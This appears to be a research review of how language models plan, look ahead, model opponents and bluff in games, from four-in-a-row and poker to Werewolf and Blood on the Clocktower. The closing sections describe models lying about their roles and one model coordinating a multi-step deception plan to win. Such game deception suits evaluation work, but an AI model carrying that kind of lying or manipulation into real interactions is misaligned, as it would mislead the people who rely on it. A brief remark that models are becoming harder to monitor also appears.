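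GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. If a model wrote that it could play at (2,4) and that the opponent might then reply at (1,3) or (2,2), the tree has one candidate move with two replies below it. To check these trees, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6 per cent of cases, and the two trees matched completely in 75 per cent.

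Models that wrote about more moves won more games. GPT-OSS-120B played at two levels of reasoning effort, and at the higher level it produced larger trees of moves and won more often. Chen and colleagues conclude that the extra search caused the improvement. The experiment shows that more reasoning helps, but the longer traces may also have included more careful reading of the board, which could explain some of the improvement.

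The trees were shallow, with a maximum depth that averaged 1.78 plies across the 14 models. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research estimated that human players look 4 to 6 plies ahead, with experts looking further than beginners.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether depth or breadth better predicted a model's win rate, where breadth is the number of first moves a model considered. Breadth was a clear predictor (p = 0.0025), and depth had no detectable effect once they accounted for breadth (p = 0.82). But the analysis had only 14 data points, one per model, and models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from depth.

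### Which moves in the tree affect the choice

A model might write about a distant move and then ignore it. To find out, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the search tree. They began with a formula, h(s), that scores a position s without looking ahead:

h(s) = w₀ × (own centre score − opponent's centre score) + Σ wᵢ × (C₁ × own patternsᵢ − C₂ × opponent's patternsᵢ).

The centre score is higher for pieces near the middle of the board. The patterns are two, three or four pieces in an unblocked line, with separate counts for connected and unconnected pairs. The weights w are the values that best fitted each model's moves. The factors C₁ and C₂ let threats count for more or less depending on whose turn it is.

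The researchers compared three ways of using the tree to get the value V of a candidate move:

- **Full-tree:** Apply h only at the ends of the tree, then work backwards by the minimax rule. V(s) = h(s) at an end, max V(s′) when it is the model's turn, and min V(s′) when it is the opponent's turn, where s′ stands for the positions that follow s in the tree.
- **Myopic:** Score the position immediately after the candidate move and ignore everything later, so V(s) = h(s).
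- **Discount:** Mix the two. On the opponent's turn, V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × min V(s′), and on the model's turn max replaces min. The number γ lies between 0 (the same as myopic) and 1 (the same as full-tree).

The predicted probability of choosing candidate i is exp(Vᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Vⱼ) over all the candidates in the tree. Take the earlier example, in which move A looks worth +5 but falls to −3 after the best reply, while move B stays at +1:

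| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | −3 | +1 | 2% |
| Discount, γ = 0.25 | +3 | +1 | 88% |
| Myopic | +5 | +1 | 98% |

The full-tree rule counts only replies that appear in the trace, so it would also favour A if the model never wrote about the opponent's best reply to A.

Llama 3.3 70B produced too few usable trees, which left 13 models. For all 13, the myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. In the earlier research on people, the rule that used the tree predicted moves better than the myopic one.

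The result may depend on the formula for h, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general set of patterns. The myopic rule still did better for all 13 models. But γ rose to 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B (high), 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B (medium), and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, so deeper moves may have had some influence on these models.

The "myopic" rule is also less short-sighted than its name suggests. It scores positions in which the opponent is about to move, and one of its patterns is an unblocked row of three, which the opponent can complete immediately. A player who recognises that pattern would make the same choice as one who looks one ply further and sees the loss. The comparison is therefore better evidence against long look-ahead than against looking two plies ahead.

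### Deleting parts of the trace

The fitted rules show only that certain choices and trees are correlated. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted text from the traces of three models, gave each edited trace back to the model that wrote it, and asked for a move. If the deleted text had affected the original move, the new move should often be different.

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with its role and the future moves it mentioned. The researchers always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so the model being tested couldn't repeat it. They then removed the branch about the move the tested model had chosen, and put parts of it back. As a control, they made the same edits to the largest branch about a different move.

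| Edit | Moves changed, chosen branch | Moves changed, control branch |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Put back paragraphs that mention only the candidate move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Also put back paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision from the trace changed between 0.0 and 2.1 per cent of moves. Removing the chosen branch changed a third or more, so the trace does affect which move the model makes. But as long as the model had the paragraphs about the candidate move itself, the deeper material made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that models write out deep look-ahead but fail to act on it.

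This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. A model may explore a long line of play and then write "so (1,4) looks strong". Because that sentence mentions only the candidate move, the researchers would have put it back, even though it contains the verdict from the deeper search. The experiment shows that a model can repeat its choice without rereading its deeper analysis, but not that the analysis had no influence on the original choice. A better test would also remove these verdicts, or change a deep line so that it leads to a different verdict.

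The study has other limits, some of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It covers one game and 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and leaves out most of the strongest systems of that time. The comparison with people is also uneven. Researchers inferred human depth by fitting a search model to people's moves, which can detect look-ahead that people didn't put into words, whereas the depth for language models includes only moves that they wrote down.

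### Look-ahead in new card games

The card games of Shadarevian and colleagues give more favourable evidence. The researchers divided their 50 games into thirds by temporal contingency, which is how much the choice of action depends on what happens later. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 1.8 chips per game in the lowest third, 3.0 in the middle and 5.0 in the highest.

The pattern remains when we exclude Llama 3.3 70B, a very weak model. The gap between first and last place is then about 1.3 chips over all the games and 3.2 in the eight games with the highest temporal contingency. Some of this increase may come from higher stakes, or from hidden cards, which also raise the score. Still, the strongest models gain most in the games where a player has to consider what will happen later, as we would expect if they plan better.

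The researchers also gave four models low and high limits on their reasoning. Each pair of results comes from the same deal against the same opponent.

| Model | Gain from more reasoning (chips per game) | 95% range | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | +0.40 to +0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to +1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to +0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to +2.00 | 32 |

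All four models improved with extra reasoning, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is statistically significant, and it is based on only three games. If extra reasoning made no difference, all four results would still be positive about one time in 16. The test also doesn't show whether the models used the extra reasoning to look ahead, estimate odds or reread the rules.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 9,778 traces for planning on a scale from 0 to 3. A trace scored 0 if it discussed only the present, 1 if it mentioned later turns in general terms, 2 if it included one "if this happens, then" case, and 3 if it included two or more. The difference in chips associated with each extra point was 0.93 chips higher in the third of games with the highest temporal contingency than in the other games (p = 0.007).

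This link between planning and winnings could have other causes. For example, a model may write more about the future when it holds good cards and has something to plan for. The result also depends on the choice of measures. The estimate fell to 0.71 chips (p = 0.046) after the researchers accounted for the size of the game, and it was not significant with an earlier version of their complexity scores. However, four model judges from three companies found the same pattern in a sample of 869 traces, so the result doesn't depend on one model's judgement.

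More surprisingly, the models' planning scores did not rise noticeably with temporal contingency and were slightly lower in larger games, even though both kinds of game call for more planning. Models may therefore benefit from planning without being good at deciding when to do it.

### Whether the findings conflict

These findings seem to contradict those from four-in-a-row, but both could be right, partly because they involve different amounts of look-ahead. In the card games, a model made only two or three decisions per deal on average, and a trace could get the top planning score by considering two possibilities. A player could do well at this and still be unable to use a five-ply line of play.

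The two studies also depend on different models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra gained most as temporal contingency rose, and Chen and colleagues examined neither. DeepSeek V3.1, which was in both studies, showed almost no change. The open models of 2025 may well have made little use of deep look-ahead, while the best models of 2026 make more. These experiments can't settle this, because the stronger models have not been tested with deletion.

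An evaluator could test how far a model looks ahead without using its reasoning traces, by finding positions where a two-ply search and a four-ply search recommend different moves. Models that often choose the four-ply move on unfamiliar boards are either looking further ahead or judging positions unusually well. Giving the same models less time to reason would help separate these explanations, since this should impair a quick judgement less than a search. Such tests are becoming more important because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. A trace that shows little look-ahead is therefore weak evidence that the model did little.

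### Look-ahead inside the network

Researchers can also look for planning in a model's internal calculations. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which produces many numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to read information, such as a future move, from the activations. *Activation patching* replaces some activations with those from a different input to see whether the output changes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, while patching can show that the network uses it.

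The clearest evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that is not a language model. It normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Without the search program, the network processes a position once and suggests a move. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

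In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. Leela's network stores information about each square separately, so the researchers could disturb the information for one square at a time. In one layer, disturbing the square where White's second move lands had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Among squares with no known role in the solution, even the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to only about 37 per cent. The researchers could also use a probe to predict White's second move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

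The network had therefore learned to look at least three plies ahead in these positions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and don't claim that the network uses it everywhere. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network could process information up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, but that this varied greatly with the position.

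A wrong move does not prove that a player failed to look ahead, because a network may find the right move and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the solution but the final output was wrong. The network showed the usual signs of look-ahead on these puzzles too. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers tended to replace it with a quieter move. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

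Most of this research on language models is about planning which words to write. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyme such as "rabbit" before it wrote the line leading up to it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) recounts. Changing the planned word inside the model also changed the rest of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it represents a future word internally and that representation causes it both to write the word and to prepare for it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Switching off its internal signals for "accountant" made it less likely to write "an". In rhyming couplets, though, the models often identified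 a rhyme in advance but rarely shaped the line to lead up to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. In the largest models they tested from three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma 3 27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, because those models used the last word of the first line instead of the information at the line break.

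*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) applied probes to models as they wrote out their reasoning, and found that the probes could generally predict only a short stretch of what came next. The probes could predict further ahead in tasks with a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. The generally short range suggests that the models worked out most of their reasoning as they wrote it. This doesn't limit how far models can plan in writing, since a model can write down a possible future and read it back.

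A game player must also consider moves that it ends up rejecting. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for signs of these unchosen options in simple symbolic environments. In an early experiment, a probe could find the right answer by identifying the chosen option and eliminating it. Sion therefore built pairs of tasks in which the chosen option stayed the same and only the continuation of an unchosen one differed. The probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.18). The information may still have been present in a form this probe couldn't read. Sion notes that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found traces of unused correct continuations in several other tasks.

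## Testing whether a model adapts to its opponent

A player who looks ahead has to assume something about how the opponent will reply. Minimax assumes the strongest reply, but a player who knows the opponent's habits can often earn more. A test of this skill has to separate three abilities:

- **Playing safely** means using a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.
- **Exploiting a known strategy** means finding a best response when the player already knows how the opponent plays.
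- **Inferring an unknown strategy** means working out from the opponent's moves how they play.

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 20 per cent each. Equilibrium play scores 0 a round on average, while a player who knows the percentages can average 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 by always playing paper.

A player who doesn't know the opponent's strategy has to collect evidence first. This opponent plays six rocks in ten rounds on average, but an opponent who chooses at random also plays at least six about 8 per cent of the time. Eighteen rocks in 30 rounds is stronger evidence, because a random opponent has only about a one in 400 chance of playing that many or more. A player who plays safely for ten rounds and then switches to paper can expect 8 points over 30 rounds, compared with 12 for one who knew the strategy from the start and 0 for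 one who never adapts.

### Playing against a known program

Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether models exploit an opponent's weaknesses. The opponents were programs that three models had written for 20 of the study's card games. In one condition, the rulebook also included the opponent's program and a plain-language description of it. In the other, the model played the same deals against the same program without seeing its code or the description. The descriptions were accurate enough that independent readers used them to predict the program's move correctly in all 755 sampled situations.

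Five models played with the program disclosed, and three of them also played with it hidden. Disclosure added 0.72 chips per game on average (95 per cent range 0.19 to 1.30). GPT-5.4 gained 0.87 chips, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.90 and Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.45. Only GPT-5.4's gain was statistically significant by itself.

For five of the games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program. They then scored each model's efficiency:

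efficiency = (model's result − worst result) / (best result − worst result).

| Model | Program disclosed | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 come from luck in the sample of deals. With disclosure, the 95 per cent ranges for the top four models all include 1 but reach down to about 0.8. Without disclosure, the range for GPT-5.4 tops out at 0.90 and the range for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.84. Four of the five models came close to exploiting the programs fully, at least in games small enough to solve. The models had to understand a written program and find a reply to it, so Llama's low score could reflect trouble with either task.

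The hidden scores of 0.7 to 0.8 are not evidence that the models worked out what the programs were doing, because sensible play does fairly well against most strategies. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the best response earns 0.4 and the worst, always playing scissors, earns −0.4. Equilibrium play earns 0, halfway between the two, so its efficiency is 0.5 without any adaptation.

### Why a single deal cannot show learning

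As in the tournament, each match was a single deal, and the model had no record of earlier matches. It could respond to a bet, but one bet doesn't show whether an opponent bets with every hand or only with good ones. The model therefore had to rely on what it expected of opponents in general.

Such expectations decided several results in the three-card game where GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each bluff against Llama 3.3 70B. A player who remembered earlier deals could have noticed that Llama always called. When DeepSeek V3.1 held the queen, it called every bet because it assumed the bettor was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. The bettor almost always held the king, but DeepSeek had no way to learn this.

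This may also be why reasoning about the opponent had little visible benefit in the tournament. Gemini 3 Flash scored the models' traces for opponent modelling as well as for planning. Each extra point for opponent modelling was associated with only 0.08 more chips in the third of games with the most opponent dependence than in the third with the least (standard error 0.21). Opponent modelling might help much more in a longer match.

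### Estimating reasoning depth from choices

Even a single choice gives some evidence of what a player expects others to do. In a game that economists often use, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random, with an average of 50, should pick 33. Economists call the random players level 0 and the player who responds to them level 1. A level 2 player expects everyone else to pick 33, and so should pick 22. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0, the equilibrium.

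Reasoning at a deeper level isn't always better. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) reports that people's first guesses cluster near 37, and that frontier models in a 2025 experiment guessed around 18. The best reply to an average of 37 is about 25, so those models reasoned too deeply for a game against people.

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimated the depth of reasoning that best explained each model's choices, testing 22 models in 13 games with small payoff tables. Most earlier research had measured how close a model came to equilibrium, which doesn't show why it missed. Each model made 30 separate choices in each game, with no record of earlier ones.

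Their method assumes that a level-k player expects a mixture of lower-level opponents and picks better actions more often, but not always. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(γkU(a)) / Σ exp(γkU(b)),

where U(a) is the payoff the player expects from a, and the sum covers every available action b. A larger γ makes the player more consistent. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of choices made at level k is τᵏe^(−τ)/k!, where τ is the average level. A computer finds the τ and γ that make the model's 30 choices most likely, and τ is the estimated reasoning depth.

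One of the games rewards cooperation. If both players choose A, each gets 8, and if both choose B, each gets 5. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 7. Against a random player, choosing A earns 4 on average and choosing B earns 6. With γ = 1, a level-1 player therefore chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12 per cent. A level-2 player who expects level 0 and level 1 equally often chooses A 0.2 per cent of the time.

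The three leading models had very different depths in different games:

| Model | Competitive | Cooperation | Mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |

The mixed-motive game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Jia and colleagues attribute the differences to reasoning styles, such as guarding against the worst outcome or forming a belief about the other player. They also found that longer reasoning traces did not consistently lead to better choices.

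But a low τ doesn't always mean shallow reasoning. Suppose a model chooses A all 30 times in the cooperation game. The formula never gives A a probability above one half, so the best fit is random choice, which means a depth of 0. Yet when both players choose A, they reach an equilibrium that is also the best outcome for both. The same problem arises in the mixed-motive game, where a model that cooperates because it cares about the joint result also appears to have a depth of 0. GPT-o1's score of 0.14 is therefore poor evidence that it failed to think about the other player.

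An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, reported that 17 of the models and prompt settings reached greater depths than human players in one game. The models could not learn about an opponent there either, so the comparison covers only first assumptions.

### Repeated games with two choices

Learning about an opponent requires repeated play and a record of earlier rounds. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play ten-round games in which each player chose between two options. After every round, the harness added both players' choices and scores to the prompt. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all now several generations old.

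In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual betrayal. A player who betrayed a cooperating partner got 10 and the partner got 0. One scripted partner betrayed GPT-4 in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 began by cooperating, then betrayed this partner in every remaining round.

Akata and colleagues call this behavior unforgiving, but a player who had worked out the partner's script would do the same, because betrayal earned 10 a round from then on and cooperation would have earned 8. When the researchers told GPT-4 about the script in advance, it betrayed the partner in all ten rounds, which is the best response. This game therefore can't show whether a model is retaliating for an earlier betrayal or exploiting a generous partner.

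The researchers' version of Battle of the Sexes is more revealing. In this game, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 and the other 7. If they choose different events, both get nothing. The scripted partner alternated between the two events, starting with GPT-4's favourite.

GPT-4 chose its favourite option every time, so it matched the partner in only half the rounds and earned 50 points. It could have earned 85 by following the partner's pattern from the start. It made the same mistake when the researchers changed the story, the labels, the order of the options and the units of the payoffs.

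The researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next choice, to find out whether it had missed the pattern. It predicted correctly from round 5 onwards when it was playing, and from round 3 onwards when it was watching two other players. It had inferred the pattern but had not acted on it. When they asked it to predict before choosing, it began alternating in round 5. A player who starts alternating then can still earn 71 points.

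This is good evidence that a model can infer how an opponent plays without exploiting it. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) similarly reports a gap between models' knowledge and their actions in poker. But in most of the repeated games, Akata and colleagues limited GPT-4's answers to one token, so it couldn't write out any reasoning before choosing. A model that writes a long reasoning trace may predict the opponent's move without being asked separately.

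The researchers also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without the request to predict first. With the request, the two players matched more often in Battle of the Sexes and the people scored higher (p < 0.001). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the request made no detectable difference to people's scores (p = 0.64). Since people adapt too, some of the better coordination may have come from their side, an uncertainty that a scripted partner avoids.

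Later models varied widely in how well they coordinated. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which also used a repeated Battle of the Sexes, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the final rounds, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Growing coordination is a sign of adaptation, but two language models may also settle on the same choice because they have similar tendencies.

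Teo looked for changes in players' contributions over ten rounds of a public goods game. Each of four players has 20 tokens per round, and each token put into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gets back 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets only 0.4. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less as they see others holding back. In groups of Qwen 2.5 agents, using models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, contributions stayed level or rose. The agents did not contribute less when told they were in the last round, although nobody could punish them afterward.

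The last-round result suggests that the agents did not work backwards from the end of the game. Their steady contributions are weaker evidence, because an agent whose partners keep contributing has no reason to expect them to stop. The models are also small and date from 2024. More generally, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that research of this kind has typically used models with a scripted prompt and no added reasoning methods or tools.

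### The MindGames competition

*MindGames* tested far more elaborate agents. Its competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, received 944 agents from 76 teams. Some were specially trained models, while others combined a model with memory, structured prompts or code. One division limited teams to open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other allowed any model. The agents played 29,571 games, first on an open ladder where teams could keep improving them, then in a final round where teams could no longer change them and ratings were reset.

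Two of the four games depend heavily on working out how opponents play over several rounds. In Colonel Blotto, two players each secretly divide the same number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. For example, with 20 troops and three battlefields, an opponent who always sends 10, 10 and 0 loses to 11, 0 and 9, but a player who keeps repeating that winning division can be beaten by 0, 10 and 10. The other game is a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players exchange messages before each secret choice.

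The other two games are Codenames, a team word game, and Secret Mafia, a hidden-role game. Invalid moves affected the ratings in both, but more severely in Secret Mafia, where an agent's rating could rise because other agents broke the rules. *MindGames* describes the ratings in Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma as more reliable.

An agent can earn a reliable rating without adapting to its opponents. In Colonel Blotto, for example, an agent that divides its troops unpredictably may win often without learning anything about them. Games were also short, averaging about seven turns in Colonel Blotto and ten in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which left little time to collect evidence. The best agents relied on explicit structure added by their designers, so any adaptation could come from code that tracks the opponent's moves rather than from the model.

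The organisers released the record of every turn, so researchers can check whether an agent's choices moved towards a best response during a game. They also released a fixed set of strong agents, built on small models, that rarely made errors. An evaluator could have a new agent play against them with and without its record of earlier rounds, and compare the results.

### Poker with and without memory

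Two poker experiments in 2026 varied the agents' memory. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet, played 100 hands per session. They could keep notes between hands in half of the 20 sessions. They received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

Agents with memory soon wrote notes such as "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn", and some later described what opponents thought of them. Lin and Hou report no opponent models in the sessions without memory. But two language models rated the agents partly by reading samples of their notes, and the agents without memory were not allowed to write any. The difference may therefore reflect only whether the agents could write notes.

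Stronger evidence would be that the notes were accurate and improved the agents' play. Of 56 labels that agents gave to opponents, 55 per cent pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.50). More emphatic labels did tend to describe opponents whose play was more unusual (r = 0.36).

Lin and Hou also compared play before and after an agent first labelled an opponent. The average shift in behaviour was 0.51 on their combined scale, compared with 0.27 around arbitrary moments for agents without memory, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Agents may write a label just after an unusual run of hands, and their play could then return to normal regardless of the note.

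The experiment also couldn't show that memory increases winnings. All three agents at a table had the same memory setting, and one agent's gains were the others' losses, so the average result was zero with or without memory. A better test would seat an agent with memory against opponents that don't change, then repeat the same deals with the agent's memory removed.

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) measured winnings. Seven models from different developers played 50 tournaments of 20 hands, with each player starting with $1,000 in chips. Each model could update its own notes after every hand, and in the main tournaments it started each session with empty notes. In a separate experiment, three models played ten pairs of sessions to compare starting with empty notes to starting with notes from an earlier session.

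| Model | Change per session from carrying over notes | p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +$115 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −$43 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | −$109 | 0.10 |

Singla and colleagues conclude that memory helps some models and harms others, but none of the three changes is statistically significant, so all could be due to chance. If GPT-5.4's true gain is as large as the measured one, an evaluator would need nearly 30 pairs of sessions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

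Notes from earlier sessions can also mislead a model about its current opponents. The harness hid the models' names behind aliases that stayed the same within a session. If the aliases changed between sessions, a model that trusted its notes would have applied what it wrote about one player to another, and could have lost money even if every note was right when it was written.

### A test with an opponent that changes

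A sound test should use a scripted opponent, so that the evaluator knows the best response at every point, and change the script midway. Suppose the opponent favours rock 60–20–20 for 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, then favours scissors in the same proportions for another 100. Paper now earns −0.4 a round, and the best response is rock, which earns 0.4. Different kinds of player would have these average payoffs:

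| Player | At the start | Before the change | Just after the change | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Learns once, then stops | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Keeps adapting | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Only the last player recovers. A full test would proceed as follows:

1. Check that the model knows the rules, and tell it nothing about the opponent or the change.
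2. Run matches in which the model sees the record of earlier rounds, and control matches in which it doesn't.
3. Change the opponent's strategy at a different round in each match. Vary the favoured move, so that a model with a fixed preference for paper gains no advantage on average.
4. Include matches in which the opponent never changes, to see how much the model's play drifts anyway.
5. Record the average payoff in equal blocks of rounds before and after the change.

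The recovery due to memory is the rise in payoff from just after the change to the end of the match, minus the rise over the same period in the control matches. For example, if the payoff rises from −0.3 to +0.3 with memory and from 0 to 0.05 without it, the recovery is 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 points a round. This recovery counts as adaptation if it appears across many matches and the model's moves shift towards the new best response.

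Several things can produce this pattern. For example, a player might choose whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. This rule requires remembering only one round, yet it earns 0.16 a round against the 60–20–20 opponent, both before and after the change. The evaluator therefore has to compare the payoff with the 0.4 available, not just check that it is positive. Luck typically shifts an average over 80 rounds by about 0.09, so it takes several matches to tell 0.16 from 0.4 reliably.

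Another script, in which the opponent repeats the cycle rock, scissors, paper, can show the rule more clearly. A player who tries to beat the last move loses every round after the first, while one who notices the cycle can then win every round.

A model may also improve because it has practiced the game, not because it has learned about this opponent. To check, the evaluator can give it a record of the same length from a match with a different opponent. If that helps just as much, the model has learned something general. In poker, rising stakes or shrinking stacks can also change how a model plays halfway through, so stakes and stack sizes should be the same in both halves. If the harness counts the opponent's moves and shows the model the totals, it does part of the inference for the model.

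When a model fails to adapt, asking it to predict the opponent's next move can show whether it missed a change in the opponent's play or noticed but didn't respond. Akata and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 for predictions changed how it played, so the predictions should come from separate matches.

A model that adapts to exploit its opponent can be exploited in turn. An opponent might play rock until the model settles on paper, then play only scissors. A model that keeps choosing paper loses a point every round, while one that returns to equilibrium play breaks even on average from then on. The test should therefore also report how much the model loses before it changes strategy.

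## Testing bluffing and teamwork in hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, players have to work out which side the others are on as well as how they play. Werewolf, Mafia and Blood on the Clocktower share a basic structure. A few players know who their teammates are and hide among a larger group who know only their own roles. Each round, everyone talks and then votes on whom to eliminate, until one side wins.

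Game Arena's version of Werewolf, released in February 2026, has eight players: two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night the Doctor protects one player, the Seer learns one player's role, and the werewolves choose a victim. The next day the survivors discuss what happened and vote to exile someone, and the game reveals that player's role. The village wins by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

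The village needs information to do well. If there were no Seer or Doctor and the village exiled someone at random each day, it would win about 23 per cent of games. After the first night, two werewolves and five villagers remain. The first exile removes a werewolf with probability 2/7, leaving the village a 7/15 chance of winning, or a villager with probability 5/7, leaving it a 2/15 chance. The village's overall chance of winning is therefore 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35.

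*The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026), an analysis of the television game The Traitors, explains that the traitors, who are in the minority, can exploit even random voting by agreeing on a target and passing off their votes as random. A public rule, such as voting for the person on your left, counters this by making any departure visible. Voting left wouldn't work in Game Arena's Werewolf, because everyone would get one vote and a tie exiles nobody.

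### What talking adds to a game

In Werewolf, unlike in chess, players who are secretly werewolves must give innocent explanations for what they say and do. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, a Werewolf benchmark that began with seven models, including GPT-5, describes a game in which Kimi K2, playing a werewolf, mentioned whom the werewolves had attacked. Nobody had died that night, so only the werewolves and the Witch, who can save a victim, could have known the target. When challenged, Kimi claimed to be the Witch. That explained how it knew, but the real Witch could tell it was lying and eventually poisoned it.

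Villagers have to judge testimony they can't check directly. In another of the benchmark's games, the Seer correctly accused Grok 4 of being a werewolf. Grok replied that it was the real Seer and that its accuser was a werewolf. The remaining villager believed Grok and helped vote out the Seer.

The werewolves also have to coordinate in secret and then act in public as if they hadn't. Two-player board games test none of these abilities, and poker tests only a limited form of bluffing, in which players can mislead with bets but don't have to keep a story consistent.

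### The Clocktower benchmark

In Blood on the Clocktower, every player has a character with a special power, which makes the players' stories more complicated. The good team wins by executing the Demon, who leads the evil team and kills a player each night. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, November 2026) covers 386 games in which copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the evil team. The games and the software to run them cost about $20,000 in model calls.

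GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Under the usual rating formula, Astra would be expected to win about 92 per cent of games between the two. Astra was also 580 points above GPT-5.4, released in March (Blanco, 2026, *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*).

In one game, Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5 and carried out the following plan:

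1. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns which players might be evil.
2. An evil teammate, the Baron, had a power that would still help the team after his death. He privately suggested that the Demon accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." Harper was the Demon.
3. The Demon accused the Baron, and the village executed him.
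4. The Undertaker, a good player who learns the character of anyone executed, truthfully confirmed that he had been the Baron.
5. The village now trusted the Demon more than anyone else, and evil won.

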